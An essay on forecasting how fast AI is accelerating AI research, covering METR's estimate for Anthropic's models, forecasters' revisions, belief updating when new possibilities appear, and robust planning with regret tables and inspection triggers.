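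The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores implied, which would make the acceleration smaller, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

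People also disagreed about whether the index had jumped once or begun to grow faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, with growth at the old rate before and after. The unreleased models that METR added do not fit this pattern, because they continue along the steeper line. A forum user replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

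This last disagreement makes a fairly small difference to next year's forecast. If the old rate was about 15 points a year, METR's estimate implies 29 points over the coming year, and the jump with a smaller change in slope implies about 25. The same forum user warned that the whole pattern could be noise because the error bars are large. But the user thought it most likely that progress had run at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old rate.

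METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. It guessed that AI now accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' labour must speed up about tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Better software is only one source of progress, and growth in training compute, another source, had not sped up. Software must therefore improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of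 four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees with Cotra's figure but deserves limited weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

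### How the AI Futures Project responded

Lifland and colleagues reported that, in August, the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project had given median dates for Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Even under their most aggressive model distribution, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

Their first response was to keep the model but discard most of its simulated runs, leaving only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because progress was accelerating less steeply in the runs that matched both figures.

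Keeping only the runs that match METR's uncertain estimate treats that estimate as a fact. In an invented example, AI multiplies the speed of progress by 1.1 in 80% of the runs, by 1.4 in 16% and by 1.7 in 4%. A filter at 1.7 keeps only the last group. But METR might have reported the same result if the true speedup were lower. Suppose METR was half as likely to report this result if the true speedup was 1.4 as if it was 1.7, and a tenth as likely if it was 1.1. The three groups should then have weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, so the fastest group's weight rises fivefold and the other two groups stay in the forecast.

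Filtering also assumes that the equations are right, and a surprise this large is a reason to doubt them. Suppose a forecaster had 80% trust in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and would have given it a 20% chance if the model was wrong. Their trust in the model should fall to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.040), or 44%. Lifland and colleagues therefore compared the filtered runs with simpler methods.

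| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

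Most of the simpler methods, which do not need the full model, still give dates in 2027. But they are far from independent, because they rely heavily on measurements and reports from one company, Anthropic. If its index or its staff overstated the recent gains, several of these dates would move later together.

Lifland and colleagues then listed possible reasons for the model's failure, including wrong parameter values and wrong structure, but reached no firm conclusion. The reason matters because different reasons imply different dates. In most of the runs that survived the filter, AI systems already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If that is why progress sped up, a Superhuman AI Researcher is close. But AI systems just short of Automated Coder may instead be more useful than the model assumed. In that case, much of the benefit of automated coding has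 already arrived, and research taste may still need to improve a lot.

The forecasters revised their forecast without waiting for the answer. By 10 November, five days after METR's report, they all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and Halstead now expected this milestone sooner than their August medians for Automated Coder, which is an earlier milestone. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

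The large revision for the first milestone is reasonable if METR's estimate is roughly right. The second forecast needs more caution, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. Naam adds that the length of tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated benchmark trends suggested.

The forecasters' medians had already moved to earlier dates in April, as the AI Futures Project reported, and again in August. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and sees a 20% chance of evidence that would raise this to 80%, not finding that evidence should lower the forecast to 42.5%. Three revisions in one direction are a good reason to check whether some cause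 is still getting too little weight. They don't prove a mistake, since three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

### How much redacted evidence is worth

METR stated that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence for it. The objection is strongest for the 80% figure, because the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

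Outsiders can still judge how far to trust METR. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR could also disclose where redactions had affected its findings. These facts make it unlikely that METR simply said what Anthropic wanted, but they do not rule out an honest mistake that an outside reader would have caught.

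Ignoring all secret information would also have misled people. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", but in a private version of the same report it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. After reading the private version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

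A forecaster can check how much of the surprise depends on trust by repeating the calculation with the less favourable public figure. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times and AI causes 80% of the extra, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so this result would hardly have surprised him. Most of the surprise therefore depends on preferring the estimate for Anthropic's models alone, and on accepting METR's unpublished reasons for thinking that AI caused the speed-up. A forecaster who finds METR credible but cannot check its work should move a long way towards the new dates while still giving substantial probability to the smaller acceleration.

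Later evidence gave some support to the faster reading. Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly, but that their capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

### Learning of a possibility nobody had listed

The AI Futures Project had considered an acceleration of 1.7 times and thought it unlikely. Ordinary probability theory covers that case, because the evidence raises the probability of a possibility already considered. Awareness growth, by contrast, means learning of a possibility that one had not considered, so there was no earlier probability to raise.

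In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when a forecaster learns of a new possibility. Ordinary updating keeps the ratios between the remaining probabilities when a possibility is removed, and their rule does the same for the existing probabilities when one is added. Suppose a forecaster expects a delay in AI development and gives a 60% chance that chips will be the cause and a 40% chance that regulation will be. The forecaster then learns that insurers might refuse to cover new data centres, and gives this cause a 20% chance. The old probabilities shrink by a fifth, to 48% for chips and 32% for regulation, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

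Karni and Vierø derived the rule from people's choices. If learning about insurers does not change which of two bets on chips and regulation someone prefers, the relative probability of chips and regulation should not change either. But the theory does not determine how much probability the new possibility should receive, so the forecaster has to get that from evidence or from the catch-all. If the forecaster began with 54% for chips, 36% for regulation and 10% for "something else", they could move 6 points from the catch-all to insurers without changing the other two. If insurers deserve 20%, the catch-all was too small, and some of the probability has to come from chips and regulation as well.

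A new possibility should sometimes change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a person who sees their partner enter a friend's house after claiming to be working late. The person suspects an affair until someone suggests that the two are planning a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely compared with ordinary friendship, because a party would also explain the evidence that pointed to an affair.

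Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI progress has accelerated and an 80% chance that it is steady. A new model then gets a record benchmark score, which had a 60% chance under acceleration and a 10% chance under steady progress. The forecaster now gives acceleration 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. A colleague then suggests a cause nobody had considered, that the test answers leaked into the training data. If a leak has a 30% chance whether or not progress has accelerated, and would guarantee a record, the score had a 72% chance under acceleration and a 37% chance under steady progress. The probability of acceleration falls to 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.296), or 33%.

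Keeping the 60/40 ratio would have been a mistake because it depended on a reading of the score that no longer holds. The 20/80 ratio from before the score was still sound. A forecaster who learns of a new possibility can therefore return to the probabilities they held before the recent evidence, add the new possibility to them, and weigh the evidence again.

In *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Christoph Becker and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered experiments on how people revise their beliefs after an event they had no reason to foresee. Participants did not systematically depart from Karni and Vierø's rule, but they also did not seem to set aside any probability for an unknown event beforehand. This fits the car fault-tree experiments, in which people gave the catch-all too little probability. The result doesn't show that forecasters will handle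 a leaked benchmark correctly, because simple laboratory events are much easier to separate from earlier evidence than causes of AI progress are.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether such surprises make people more cautious. Friederike Mengel, Elias Tsakas and Alexander Vostroknutov found that people who had faced lotteries with undisclosed outcomes later avoided high-variance bets more often. Wenjun Ma and Burkhard Schipper found no significant effect in a similar experiment.

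The forum user dprkay noticed that METR's published assessment replaces one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the acceleration with the words "redacted non-AI factor". An outside forecaster knows that this cause exists and that AI is not part of it, but cannot estimate how long it will last or whether other companies share it, so it belongs in the catch-all until someone describes it.

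### Planning without a single probability

People who must act on a forecast cannot always wait for forecasters to settle such questions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND, describes an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

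Plans are often compared by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. In this invented example, a government chooses how to prepare for automated AI research. The figures are total costs in billions of dollars, including damage from being unprepared.

| Plan | Arrives in 2027 | Arrives in 2030 | Arrives after 2035 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
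| Full programme now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 40 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Small start, expand on a trigger | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The small start is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but its largest regret is the smallest of any plan's. Probabilities still matter, but they don't need to be precise. If the government ignores the middle future, the small start has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of arrival in 2027 is between about 11% and 54%, so forecasters who disagree by 30 percentage points can recommend the same plan. A reader fully convinced by the November forecasts might put the chance at 65%, and should then prefer the full programme.

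In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when human-level AI will arrive. They note that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They call for plans for AI that can serve new objectives, adapt to unexpected developments and withstand shocks. They also recommend monitoring AI much more often than once a year and agreeing in advance on what should trigger a reassessment.

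Their examples of triggers are AI systems that complete multi-week software projects on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. These concern the right quantities, but people would disagree about whether either had happened. A system might complete such a project only once in a hundred attempts, and the share of research automated depends on whether people measure it by hours, tasks or value.

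Anthropic's safety policy shows how detailed a trigger needs to be. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold specifies a quantity, a baseline and a cause, but METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold based on expected rather than observed progress.

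Under a better-specified trigger, an outside evaluator might assess three named companies every quarter with a fixed method. If two assessments in a row put the 95% interval for a company's rate of progress over the past year entirely above 1.3 times its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, a named agency would have to begin inspecting that company's new models before the company uses them for research. The agency would have 30 days to start, and would already have the staff and legal authority. METR's public interval for Anthropic would count as the first of the two assessments.

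Requiring two consecutive assessments before acting reduces false alarms but delays action by three months. If each assessment has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1%. The real figure would be higher because quarterly assessments of the past year share most of their data. If the rate of progress has doubled, the field advances as much during the delay as it used to in six months. A government that fears a fast takeoff more than an unnecessary inspection should act on the first assessment.

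Analysts using this method choose which futures to test, so a cause missing from the forecast can also be missing from the plan. Adding more futures helps only up to a point, because a single far-fetched future can determine the maximum regret. For example, if analysts added a future in which all computer networks fail permanently, the plan with the smallest maximum regret might be to run the whole government on paper.

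Trying to cover everything can also leave every preparation too small to work. If a government divides $20 billion equally among 20 possible crises, each gets $1 billion. If each preparation needs at least $3 billion to be effective, the government is ready for none of them, when it could have prepared for six. The best way around this limit is to choose preparations that serve several futures. A stockpile of chips is useful mainly in an embargo, but a team that can quickly test a new model would be valuable whether automated research arrives in 2027 or 2035.
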